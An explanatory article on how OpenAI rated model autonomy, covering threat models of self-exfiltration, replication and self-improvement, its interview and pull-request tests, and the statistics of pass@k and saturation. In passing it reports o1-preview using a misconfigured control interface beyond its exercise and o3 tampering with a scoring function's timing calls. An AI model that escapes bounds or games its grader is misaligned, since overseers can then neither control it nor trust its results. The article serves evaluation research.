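# How OpenAI retired its early autonomy tests and divided its model autonomy category

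## Model autonomy as a risk category and how its levels were defined

Model autonomy was a risk category in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI rated its models under this category from December 2023 to April 2025, when it replaced the category with three narrower ones. Model autonomy covered a model's ability to act on its own over many steps: to write and run software, obtain money or computing power, copy itself to other machines, and carry out AI research. OpenAI based its ratings on tests that included its own job interview questions for research engineers, and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models.

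OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave two reasons for tracking model autonomy. The first is that autonomy lets people run misuse at scale, in a form that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down. A model that only answers questions does harm mainly through the person who acts on the answer, at that person's pace. If the model can do the work itself, one person can run many copies of it at the same time. The second reason, which does not depend on a malicious user, is that autonomy is a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement and resource acquisition.

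Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, from the developer's servers to a machine the developer does not control, so the copy keeps running even if the original is switched off. Self-improvement means that a model does AI research that makes AI systems more capable, including itself or its successors. OpenAI worried about a cycle in which each improvement makes further improvements easier, an "intelligence explosion" that could happen too fast for people to anticipate and react. Resource acquisition means getting money, accounts and computing power. OpenAI's examples were starting a rented server on Amazon's cloud service and completing a paid task on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. These abilities support one another, since an escaped copy needs a machine to run on, which costs money.

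### The beta framework and its deployment rule

OpenAI published the beta on December 18, 2023, and limited it to catastrophic risk, which it defined as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the death or severe harm of many people. The beta tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy. A model could rate Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. OpenAI called its estimates of where the levels lay speculative and expected to refine them.

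Every model was to have two ratings in each category. The pre-mitigation rating described the model without safety measures, and for this OpenAI planned to test versions that it had deliberately trained further for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation rating described the model with safety measures in place, such as training it to refuse certain requests or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI then committed itself to these rules:

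- It would deploy a model only if the post-mitigation rating was Medium or below in every category.
- It would develop a model further only if the post-mitigation rating was High or below.
- Once a model reached High before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would harden its security so that nobody could steal the weights.

The deployment rule allowed OpenAI to release a model rated High before mitigation if safeguards lowered its rating to Medium. Restricting release to trusted parties might count as one such safeguard. For a model rated Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

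A Preparedness team ran the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and made recommendations. OpenAI's leadership then made the decision, which the board of directors could overrule.

### The levels of model autonomy

The definitions below closely paraphrase the beta. In them, a scaffold is the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, files and repeated attempts, and a repository is the collection of code that makes up a software project.

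| Level | Ability that defined the level | OpenAI's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model can take single actions when someone explicitly instructs it to. | Each step is generally clear and people can easily understand the outcome. |
| Medium | The model can reliably complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources; or, with a basic scaffold, it can use off-the-shelf software to carry out well-specified coding tasks on a standalone, toy or handcrafted repository. | Such tasks show a strong understanding of programming and a moderate ability to handle real-world errors. |
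| High | The model can carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks on a production codebase that would be a significant step toward self-improvement. | This would speed up AI research immediately, though it does not show that the model can keep improvements coming, and limited computing power still holds the model back. |
| Critical | The model can survive and replicate in the wild at a profit with minimal human instruction; or exfiltrate itself under current security; or conduct AI research fully autonomously. | People would find such a model very hard to control, and autonomous research could set off an intelligence explosion. |

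OpenAI's example of a High task was using the company's internal tools and documentation to produce a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) that trains a new model on highly diverse data to improve its code editing. Its example of fully autonomous research was finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency.

Medium includes acquiring resources and Critical includes survival, replication and escape, but High, oddly, covers only machine learning research. A model that became very good at renting servers and copying itself but remained a poor researcher would have stayed at Medium until it qualified as Critical. Because OpenAI's obligations began at High, such a model would not have triggered them until then.

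The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related objection in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, arguing that the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high. He welcomed the beta and thought it better than he had expected, but he also thought it depended on OpenAI honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. His complaint about autonomy has some force, because the rule as written would let OpenAI release a model that reliably chained actions together and acquired resources, with no safeguard against either. OpenAI's case for its High threshold was that a model starts to speed up AI research itself once it can do open-ended research tasks, and nothing in the definition of Medium comes near that.

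OpenAI did not have to apply the rule to autonomy in 2024. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 rated o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first models trained to reason at length before answering, Low for autonomy. The *o1 System Card* of December 2024 gave the full o1 the same rating. The stated reason was that o1 did not advance self-exfiltration, self-improvement or resource acquisition enough to indicate Medium.

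In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work, and it kept High and Critical with new definitions. On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the company designated a model Critical for the first time, for its cybersecurity capability. It makes no such claim about autonomous research. In a blog post that month, quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is revising the framework again. Much of the document still dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

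### Tests as proxies for a threshold

Developers use proxies to test for the Critical level, because releasing a model to see whether it survives would be unsafe. They pick a smaller task that a model would have to manage before it could do the dangerous one, measure how often it succeeds, and infer from the score how close the model is to the threshold.

The beta included a mock scorecard with examples of such tasks and with letters in place of most of the percentages. Its hypothetical autonomy tests measured whether a model could buy server space, find and complete freelance jobs, game the scoring of a structured exercise, do long-term research engineering, or break through the defenses around its own weights. The imaginary model could buy servers with an extensive scaffold and finish freelance jobs with some help, but it failed entirely at research engineering and at breaching those defenses.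 OpenAI rated it Medium before mitigation and Low afterward, when it could no longer chain actions together. Lowering a rating by removing the ability makes little sense for products that people buy because they act on their own, and by 2025 OpenAI was writing that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

The Preparedness team used "indicators" to map test results to potential risk levels. When a model met an indicator threshold or seemed to be approaching it, the Safety Advisory Group analyzed the data further before deciding on a rating. In the 2025 version, OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies" and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance, but the group still makes the judgment.

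Inferring from a proxy test whether a model has reached a threshold can go wrong for several reasons, most obviously because the test tasks are much shorter than the real work. OpenAI noted that its interview questions take about an hour, while real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

A model can also pass a test without using the skill that the test was meant to measure. In the September 2024 card, OpenAI described a hacking exercise in which o1-preview had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a hidden text. Because of a bug, the target program never started. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine that hosted the exercise, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the text. This success is no evidence of skill at the intended exploit, but it is better evidence about autonomy,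 since the model gained further access and used it when the assigned task was impossible. OpenAI called the behavior benign but also saw elements of power seeking in it.

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The o1 cards contain a clear example from outside the autonomy category. On OpenAI's standard test of whether models avoid producing forbidden content, the older GPT-4o scored 0.99 and o1 scored 1.00, which suggests that they were equally safe. OpenAI then wrote a harder set of requests, on which GPT-4o scored 0.713 and o1 scored 0.92, a difference the standard test was too easy to show. (Both models date from 2024, and their scores are only of historical interest.) Saturation causes a further problem in tests of dangerous capability, because a near-perfect score shows that a model has passed the level of the test but not by how much.

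Contamination inflates a score because the model saw the answers in training or can look them up. To guard against it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote by hand all 164 short programming problems in their HumanEval test. They had trained their model, Codex, on code from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and they knew of more than ten such repositories with solutions to problems from a single contest site. They then published the HumanEval problems on GitHub for other researchers to use, which meant that later models could be trained on the answers. A company that keeps its questions private avoids this, but outsiders cannot check the test.

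### Why OpenAI treats a score as a lower bound

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example by writing better prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, giving it more time, or building a better scaffold. Because someone may always find a method the testers did not try, OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that its results should count as a lower bound on potential risk. Its 2025 framework still describes any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

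Tests by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, showed how much the scaffold alone can matter. METR gave an early version of o1 a set of multi-step computer tasks. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on that scaffold. METR then adapted the scaffold, including by having o1 choose among six options at each step. o1 then did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and roughly matched people who had two hours for each task. METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. METR had received no information about the tool formats on which OpenAI had trained the model, and it declined to treat the result as a good upper bound on o1's abilities.

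A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that completes a task has the ability, barring contamination or a shortcut, but failure can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers handled it badly. Yet a company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to argue from low scores. OpenAI responded by testing the "worst known case", with custom training, scaffolds and prompts, and by continuing to monitor how people use its models after release.

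The phrase "lower bound" accounts for weak elicitation, which lowers scores, but not for contamination, which can raise a score above the model's real ability.

### Counting repeated attempts: pass@k

Models produce different answers when they repeat a task, so a success rate means little unless you know how many attempts the model had. The usual notation is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt.

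Testers could make exactly k attempts and note whether any of them worked, but that estimate varies a great deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, n, counted the successes, c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. For a test with many tasks, the testers calculate the value for each task and take the average.

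If a model succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 1 − 12/16, or 25%. For pass@4, there are 1,820 ways to pick 4 of the 16 attempts, and 495 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 73%. Chen and colleagues showed that a shortcut, calculating pass@4 from the 25% as 1 − 0.75⁴, is biased. Here it gives 68%. The shortcut still seems to be in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the formula, but its example of 50 successes in 200 attempts lists a pass@10 of about 94%, which is the shortcut's value. The formula gives 95%.

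A model's score can depend heavily on k, the number of attempts it gets at each problem. In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that something can pick out the correct answer. Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing among a hundred attempts by a variant of Codex with extra training. The variant solved 77.5% of the problems when they ran each attempt against the tests that define a correct solution, and 44.5% when they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability.

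The relevant k for a dangerous ability therefore depends on whether the model can recognize a success and on the consequences of a failure. A model looking for a flaw in software on its own machine can fail a hundred times unnoticed, but one trying to copy weights past a monitored boundary may get only one try. OpenAI applied the first consideration in its system cards. It reported pass@128 for interview coding questions, because the candidate receives the tests with the problem and can check every answer before submitting one. For repairs to real software, it reported pass@1, because an engineer does not know the tests in advance.

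## The research engineer interview test and how it saturated

OpenAI's interview test measured whether a model could answer the questions that the company asks applicants for research engineer jobs, which involve building and running machine learning (ML) experiments. OpenAI took the material from an internal question bank and made two sets, one of 97 multiple-choice questions on interview topics and one of 18 self-contained coding problems that match problems in real interviews. In its overview of the autonomy tests, OpenAI described the ability being tested as "basic short horizon ML expertise".

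OpenAI already uses job interviews to predict who can do the work, so they are an obvious source for such a test. But the test included only questions a computer can mark, and none on how a candidate picks a research question or works out why an experiment failed. OpenAI also gives no scores for human candidates in its discussion of the results, so outsiders cannot tell what score would have earned a job offer.

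### Majority votes and unit tests

A model answered each multiple-choice question 32 times, and OpenAI marked only its most common answer. The company calls this cons@32, short for consensus.

Voting removes much of the luck in a single answer. Suppose a model picks the right option 60% of the time and one wrong option the other 40%. In a vote of 32 answers, the right option wins outright about 84% of the time and ties about 7% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the right option wins only about 9% of the time. The score is therefore close to a count of the questions on which the model picks the right option more often than any other, even if only slightly.

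OpenAI graded the coding problems with unit tests, short programs that check whether code returns the expected results. Candidates can run these tests before they submit their code, so OpenAI reported pass@128 alongside pass@1. Pass@128 is generous, because a model that solves a problem on only 2% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

### The scores from GPT-4o to o4-mini

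OpenAI was already using interview questions before it released the o1 series. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, scored 61% on multiple choice and 95% on the coding interview with 100 attempts per problem.

By September 2024, OpenAI was using the sets of 97 and 18 questions. It published the *o3-mini System Card* in January 2025 and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* on April 16, 2025. The table covers some of the cards that included the test. In it, "before" and "after" refer to mitigation, the safety training a model receives before release.

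| System card | Model | Multiple choice (cons@32) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 95% (pass@100) |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-4o | 59.8% | baseline for comparison |
| | o1-mini | 73.7% before, 77.3% after | |
| | o1-preview | 80.4% before, 76.8% after | 15 points above GPT-4o before (pass@1) |
| o1, December 2024 | o1 | 18 points above GPT-4o after | 10 points above GPT-4o after (pass@1) |
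| o3-mini, January 2025 | o3-mini | level with o1 | 92% after (pass@1) |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | similar to o1 | near-perfect |

These scores are now historical, and OpenAI no longer runs o3 or o4-mini in production.

With 100 attempts at each problem, GPT-4o had already come close to saturating the coding test before o1 appeared. Its 95% score amounts to about 17 problems, if OpenAI was already using the same set of 18. Pass@1 still had room to rise, and the improvement that OpenAI went on to report was in how often a model's first attempt worked. A model that needs one attempt instead of a hundred is cheaper and more dependable, but this is a gain in reliability more than in the range of problems a model can solve.

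By January 2025 most of that room had gone too. In April OpenAI wrote of the coding questions, "It seems this evaluation is saturated."

### The dispute over which o1 OpenAI tested

Although OpenAI presented o1 as the successor to o1-preview, its lead over GPT-4o in the December 2024 results was smaller than o1-preview's had been in September, on both halves of the interview test. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the September card gives figures for o1-preview before mitigation and the December card gives figures for o1 after mitigation. But people noticed that o1 also did no better than o1-preview on several other autonomy tests.

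Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange that followed in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, wrote that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, replied that the company had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training ended. Roon said this checkpoint was worse at following instructions than the released o1, and that the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

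Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse. OpenAI had published the card under o1's name on the day it released o1, and the tests were supposed to establish whether o1 was safe to release, but by Roon's account they had been run on a weaker model. Mowshowitz also doubted that OpenAI had drawn out the full ability even of that checkpoint. He pointed out that a company needs an upper bound on a model's abilities to conclude that it is safe, and OpenAI was offering a lower bound. He did not expect a retest to put o1 at High, but he thought it might belong at Medium for autonomy, and he warned that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to miss a model that was High. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results came from the released model, and had no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13.

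On December 19 OpenAI added to the card that it had run the Preparedness tests and the external red teaming, in which outside experts look for risks, on a near-final checkpoint. It had run other tests, including those for forbidden content, on the version released on December 5. The two versions shared the same base model, but the released one was better at following instructions and formatting its output correctly. OpenAI judged that the results from the checkpoint still applied. It also noted in a footnote that on December 17 it launched an improved o1, which the card does not cover.

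Mowshowitz was therefore right about the interview test and the other Preparedness results, but he went too far in applying the complaint to the forbidden-content tests. He also assumed that METR, whose results he found more alarming than OpenAI's, had tested the final o1. METR's work was part of the external red teaming, so it probably also used a pre-release version. If so, the difference between METR's results and OpenAI's is due less to the version than Mowshowitz supposed and more to elicitation, his other complaint.

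OpenAI's claim that the earlier results still applied is hard to accept without new measurements. In September the company had itself reported that the near-final o1-preview scored 28.4% after mitigation on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, while the final version scored 41.4%. OpenAI said that this difference did not change the model's rating, and the same may well have been true of o1. Roon, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defended OpenAI's approach by saying that the Preparedness tests are meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do. But a safety test has to cover the version that people will use, or one at least as capable, whereas testing a weaker version for an advertisement would only undersell the product.

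According to the o3-mini system card, OpenAI tested the launched model in every evaluation except red teaming, two persuasion tests and one run of SWE-bench Verified, so the 92% on interview coding is the released model's score. For o3 and o4-mini, the company ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates.

### What 18 problems can resolve

With 18 problems, each one is worth 5.6 percentage points. o1-preview's 15-point lead over GPT-4o is therefore fewer than three problems, and o1's 10-point lead is fewer than two. The apparent decline from o1-preview to o1 is about one problem, so this test alone was poor evidence that o1 was worse.

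The uncertainty is even larger when the 18 problems are treated as a sample for estimating how well a model would do on interview problems in general. If a model solves 17 of them, or 94%, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 73% to 99.9%. At the lower bound, a model would have a 2.5% chance of solving 17 or more, and at the upper bound, a 2.5% chance of solving 17 or fewer. Even a score of 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%.

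OpenAI's own confidence intervals estimate only how much the score would vary if the model tried the same 18 problems again. The company used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the attempts a model has already made to see how much the average varies, and it kept the set of problems fixed. OpenAI acknowledged that this can understate the uncertainty for very small datasets, and that the intervals can be too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. A model that solves every problem on every attempt gets an interval of zero width, because there are no failures to draw.

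The test was least informative at the top of the scale. A model with a true success rate of 95% would solve all 18 problems about 40% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% would do so about 83% of the time, so a single perfect score hardly distinguishes them. The difference is small for an hour's work, but it can determine whether a long project succeeds.

### Why the multiple-choice scores levelled off

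On multiple choice, the models stopped improving well below 100%. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that all models since o1 had scored similarly, but gave no reason. Scores may have levelled off earlier, with o1-preview. If GPT-4o's score had not changed since September 2024, o1's 18-point lead over it would put o1 at about 78%, between o1-preview's scores before and after mitigation.

Chance explains part of the pattern. If the 97 questions are a sample of all the questions OpenAI might have asked, a score of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. The September results also hint at how much scores can shift for no obvious reason, since o1-mini scored 3.6 points higher with safety training and o1-preview scored 3.6 points lower. Noise of this size could hide a modest improvement, but it is a weaker explanation for why several models in a row scored at the same level while their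 coding scores rose.

Some of the questions may be faulty. A score of 80% means about 19 wrong answers, and if the answer key is mistaken on some of these questions, or if two options are defensible, better models will keep losing the same points. The Preparedness team had made SWE-bench Verified to address similar faults in the original SWE-bench, which contained vague problem statements and sometimes marked correct solutions as wrong. Checking whether strong models choose the same "wrong" answer to a question could help identify faulty ones, but OpenAI did not publish results by question.

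Another possibility is that the remaining questions depend on facts the models have not learned, which extra reasoning cannot supply. OpenAI's other results are some evidence against this. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini scored 20%, compared with 47% for o1 and 49% for o3, but it did about as well as they did on the interview questions. If missing knowledge were holding the scores down, o4-mini should have scored lower than the other two there as well. However, SimpleQA covers general facts, and a small model might be much more accurate on machine learning than on other subjects.

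The voting method may also have hidden progress. If a model goes from choosing the right option on a question 60% of the time to 95%, it has become far more reliable, but its consensus score barely changes because the right option was already its most common answer. The score rises much only when the model's most common answer changes from wrong to right on other questions. The accuracy of single answers could therefore have kept improving for months while the consensus score stayed flat.

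Faulty questions combined with the effect of voting seem to be the most likely explanation, though the published results are not enough to be sure. If so, the multiple-choice set was saturated at around 80%, because its practical maximum was well below 100%.

### One hour of work and a month of work

OpenAI never presented the interview test as a measure of research ability. From September 2024 to April 2025, its cards carried nearly the same warning that success at hour-long questions does not necessarily carry over to research that takes a month or more. A month is about 170 hours of work at 40 hours a week.

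Errors accumulate over a long project. If a project has 170 one-hour steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 99% of the time would finish the project about 18% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish about once in 6,000 tries. This calculation is too pessimistic in ignoring that competent researchers notice and fix their mistakes, but too optimistic in assuming that somebody has already divided the project into well-defined steps. An interview problem is fully specified and comes with tests that show when the answer is right, whereas researchers often have to decide what the problem is and may not know for weeks whether an approach has failed.

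Results from the same period suggest that length was not the only difficulty. In April 2025, METR estimated that the length of task a model completes half the time was about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 minutes for o4-mini. So o3 failed about half of METR's 90-minute tasks but solved nearly all of OpenAI's roughly hour-long problems. The extra half hour hardly explains that difference. METR tested the models as agents, which work through a task by taking actions and dealing with the results, and the interview problems required much less of that.

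In the o3-mini card, the model that scored 92% on interview coding scored 0% when OpenAI asked it to reproduce code changes made by its own employees. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini had misunderstood how to call its tools, since it kept trying to use one that did not exist. The zero therefore exaggerates the gap in programming skill. Still, it illustrates how a model can write good code and fail at a job that requires working in an unfamiliar codebase.

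Even so, a test of hour-long problems was useful while models were failing it. A model that cannot solve a self-contained, hour-long problem is unlikely to carry out a month of research unaided, so a low score was a reason to think the High threshold was some way off, provided OpenAI had elicited the model's ability properly. A high score removed that reason but did not show that the model was close to the threshold. Once models passed the test, OpenAI had to use harder tests to argue that the threshold was still some way off.

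OpenAI rated o1-preview Low for autonomy although it had answered about four-fifths of the multiple-choice questions correctly. In January 2025 o3-mini became the first model to reach Medium for autonomy. OpenAI credited improved coding and research engineering, and the interview scores may have contributed to that judgment, but it singled out the SWE-bench Verified result. In April it decided that o3 and o4-mini fell short of High, despite near-perfect interview scores, because they performed poorly on more realistic and open-ended tasks.

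The April card is the latest known to include the interview test. It was also the first card OpenAI issued under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, so the test outlasted the model autonomy category and appeared at least once under AI self-improvement. By then OpenAI was also running tests built from its own pull requests, paid freelance jobs and published research papers, and the models still had much room to improve on all of those other tests.

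## Replicating pull requests from OpenAI's own codebase

The OpenAI PRs test checked whether a model could reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had already made. Research engineers mostly work on a large body of code that other people wrote, unlike interview candidates, who write short programs from scratch. OpenAI wanted to know if and when models could take over the research engineer's job.

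A pull request (PR) is a proposal to change the official version of a software team's code, which is kept in a repository. An engineer edits the files on a branch, a separate line of work, and the pull request shows the edits line by line for colleagues to review. If the reviewers approve, someone merges the edits into the official version. Because the repository keeps its history, anyone with access can restore the code as it stood just before a particular pull request. Old pull requests are therefore good test material, since each has a clear starting point and at least one solution.

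### One trial, step by step

OpenAI took the tasks directly from its internal pull requests and ran each trial in three steps:

1. The testers set the agent's copy of the repository to a branch from before the change and gave the agent a description of what to change.
2. The agent edited files in the codebase, using command-line tools and Python.
3. When the agent finished, OpenAI ran unit tests that the agent had not seen. The attempt succeeded only if every test for that task passed.

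People wrote the descriptions, the unit tests and some hints. OpenAI does not explain what the hints contain or when the agent receives them. These details could greatly affect how hard the tasks are, because a hint that names the right file would remove much of the work of navigating an unfamiliar codebase.

Suppose an engineer had added an option to save a training run every hundred steps. The agent would get the code without that option and a paragraph describing it. It would have to find the code that handles saving and add the option without breaking anything else. The hidden tests might check that the files appear at the right steps and that training can resume from them. An agent that saved the files correctly but broke the resume function would get no credit. This rule is sensible because a team would not merge a change that breaks something, but the resulting score does not distinguish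 a nearly correct change from a complete failure.

Hiding the tests and running them only after the agent has stopped working also makes it much harder for the agent to tamper with the scoring. OpenAI summarized an experiment in which METR asked o3 to speed up a computation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function, for example by altering the timing calls so that they recorded an implausibly short time.

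### The scores

OpenAI's written commentary gives percentages for o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and ranks the other models. In early 2026 a similar test named Monorepo-Bench replaced OpenAI PRs, so the last two rows belong to a separate series.

| Date of card | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | GPT-4o, o1 | OpenAI PRs | above o3-mini, below o3 |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI PRs | 0% |
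| April 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI PRs | 39% |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI PRs | 44% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | OpenAI PRs | highest so far |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI PRs | above GPT-5.1, a new high |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI PRs | above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a new high |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI PRs | same as GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Monorepo-Bench | close to both GPT-5.2 models |
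| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monorepo-Bench | slightly above the comparison models |

The five-point difference between o4-mini and o3 may be due to chance. OpenAI does not say in its description how many pull requests the test contains. A score of 44% would be uncertain by about 10 points in either direction if there were 100 tasks with one attempt at each, and by about 5 points if there were 400.

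### Why o3-mini scored zero

o3-mini scored 0% both with and without safety training, so refusals do not explain the result. OpenAI suspected that the model followed instructions poorly and was confused about the format for calling its tools. It was meant to act through a Python tool, but it often tried to call a tool for bash, a common command-line language, that did not exist in the test. OpenAI showed it repeated examples and told it that the format was wrong, and it kept doing so. The conversations grew long, which OpenAI thought had probably hurt the model further.

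To succeed at a task like this, an agent has to use its tools correctly and also solve the programming problem. The score is roughly the product of two numbers:

success rate = (share of attempts with working tool calls) × (success rate in those attempts)

A model that gets its tool calls right in 1 of 20 attempts, and solves 40% of the tasks when it does, would score 2%. A model that uses its tools perfectly but can solve only 2% of the tasks would get the same score, although the first model is far better at programming. When a model's tool calls almost never work, its score contains almost no information about its programming ability.

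Other results in the same card suggest that o3-mini could program much better than its score of zero indicated. It scored 92% on interview coding, and it had the highest success rate of any model on several computer tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, when the surrounding software extracted Python calls from its answers. It could evidently also work on existing code when it had suitable tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test built from GitHub issues, the launch candidate scored 39% with an older scaffold, while a slightly different version of o3-mini scored 61% with a scaffold OpenAI had designed for editing files.

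o3-mini's failure to use the tools it was given is easy to fix, either by training the model or by giving it the tool it keeps trying to use. When OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified on GPT-5 in August 2025, its scaffold did provide bash commands. Anyone who wanted to use o3-mini for a dangerous purpose could have made a similar change, so a test of dangerous capability should estimate what the model can do after the change. One could still argue that the zero was fair, because an engineer who cannot use the company's tools cannot do the job. That argument has some merit, since an agent that repeats the same mistake after many corrections is badly suited to the unsupervised work that the autonomy category was about.

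The zero also contributed to OpenAI's safety judgment that o3-mini fell short of High. OpenAI based that judgment partly on the model's poor performance on tests of real-world machine learning research, and it described OpenAI PRs as one of those tests. So it relied to some extent on a failure that it suspected came from formatting. The rating was probably right anyway, since three months later o3 scored 44% and OpenAI still judged it to be below High. Still, it is uncomfortable that the error made the model look safer and that OpenAI's staff could detect it only by reading what the model was doing.

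The same failure makes progress in engineering ability look faster than it was. Between January 31 and April 16, 2025, the score of OpenAI's newest models rose from 0% to 44%. OpenAI noted that o3 and o4-mini were both better at following instructions and using tools, so an unknown part of the rise comes from ability that o3-mini already had but could not show. Comparing o3 with o1 would measure progress better, but grading errors complicate that comparison too.

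### The grading fix

In the April 2025 card, OpenAI disclosed that its system had graded a minority of the tasks incorrectly. OpenAI fixed the problem for o3-mini and later models. For GPT-4o and o1, it reused the scores from their original cards and said these were for reference only. It estimated that correct grading might add 1 to 5 percentage points to the earlier models' scores, which it did not consider significant.

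Five extra points would double a score of 5% but change a score of 40% much less. OpenAI tested both o3 and o4-mini after the fix, so the correction does not affect the gap between them. It also does not explain o3-mini's score of zero, because OpenAI says the fix covered that model.

Since the correction would raise scores, the errors must mostly have led OpenAI to reject correct solutions. This is a common risk with hidden unit tests. If a description asks for a new function without naming it, the agent has to choose a name and cannot ask which one the tests use. It can write a correct function under an equally reasonable name and still fail every test that calls the function.

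### From OpenAI PRs to Monorepo-Bench

OpenAI never described OpenAI PRs as saturated in the cards that report it, and models kept setting new highs until December 2025. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had the highest score yet, presumably above o3's 44%, but called its gains across the self-improvement tests modest. In November, it also called the gains of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, modest. Progress on OpenAI PRs after April 2025 was therefore much slower than the jump from o3-mini to o3 suggested.

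In December, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model, did better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A week later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported the same score for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 optimized for long coding tasks. It is a little surprising that this optimization made no difference on a test of changing code, but it would make sense if the remaining failures came from unclear descriptions or unusual internal conventions, which better coding skill does not fix.

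The addendum is the latest known card to include OpenAI PRs. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it reported Monorepo-Bench instead. A monorepo is a single repository that holds code for many projects. A trial has nearly the same three steps as before, and people still write the descriptions, tests and hints. OpenAI does not mention the old test or explain the switch in its account of the new one.

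The change from OpenAI PRs to Monorepo-Bench might be little more than a new name, but OpenAI describes the two tests differently. It described OpenAI PRs as a test of machine learning research, with tasks taken directly from internal pull requests. It describes Monorepo-Bench as a test of software and research engineering, with "pull-request style contributions" to one large internal repository, so it is unclear whether every task reproduces a real pull request. The new description is more accurate about the skill tested, because carrying out a change that someone else has specified is engineering, even when the code is for research. The overlap between the two sets of tasks is unknown, so it would be a mistake to join their scores into one trend.

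Scores on Monorepo-Bench have hardly moved. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to the two GPT-5.2 models, and OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better than the models it was compared with. Over the same months, the models improved a great deal at some other long tasks, such as OpenAI's simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53%. The flat scores on Monorepo-Bench could mean that the models are near a practical maximum below 100%, as seems to have happened with the multiple-choice interview questions, or that the remaining tasks are hard in a way that recent training has not addressed. To find out which, OpenAI would need to have experienced engineers attempt the tasks that models fail, using the same descriptions and without help from colleagues. OpenAI reports no human scores in its discussion of either test.

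The latest known result from a pull-request test is GPT-5.4's, which is now out of date because OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra in September, which OpenAI calls the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, below High for AI self-improvement. By then OpenAI had also built a broader set of internal tests, which according to The Decoder include debugging research systems, speeding up training, running experiments and improving another model. Sol scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5 on an index that combines these tests. That figure cannot be converted into a pull-request score, but it suggests that models kept improving at research work after the last known Monorepo-Bench result.

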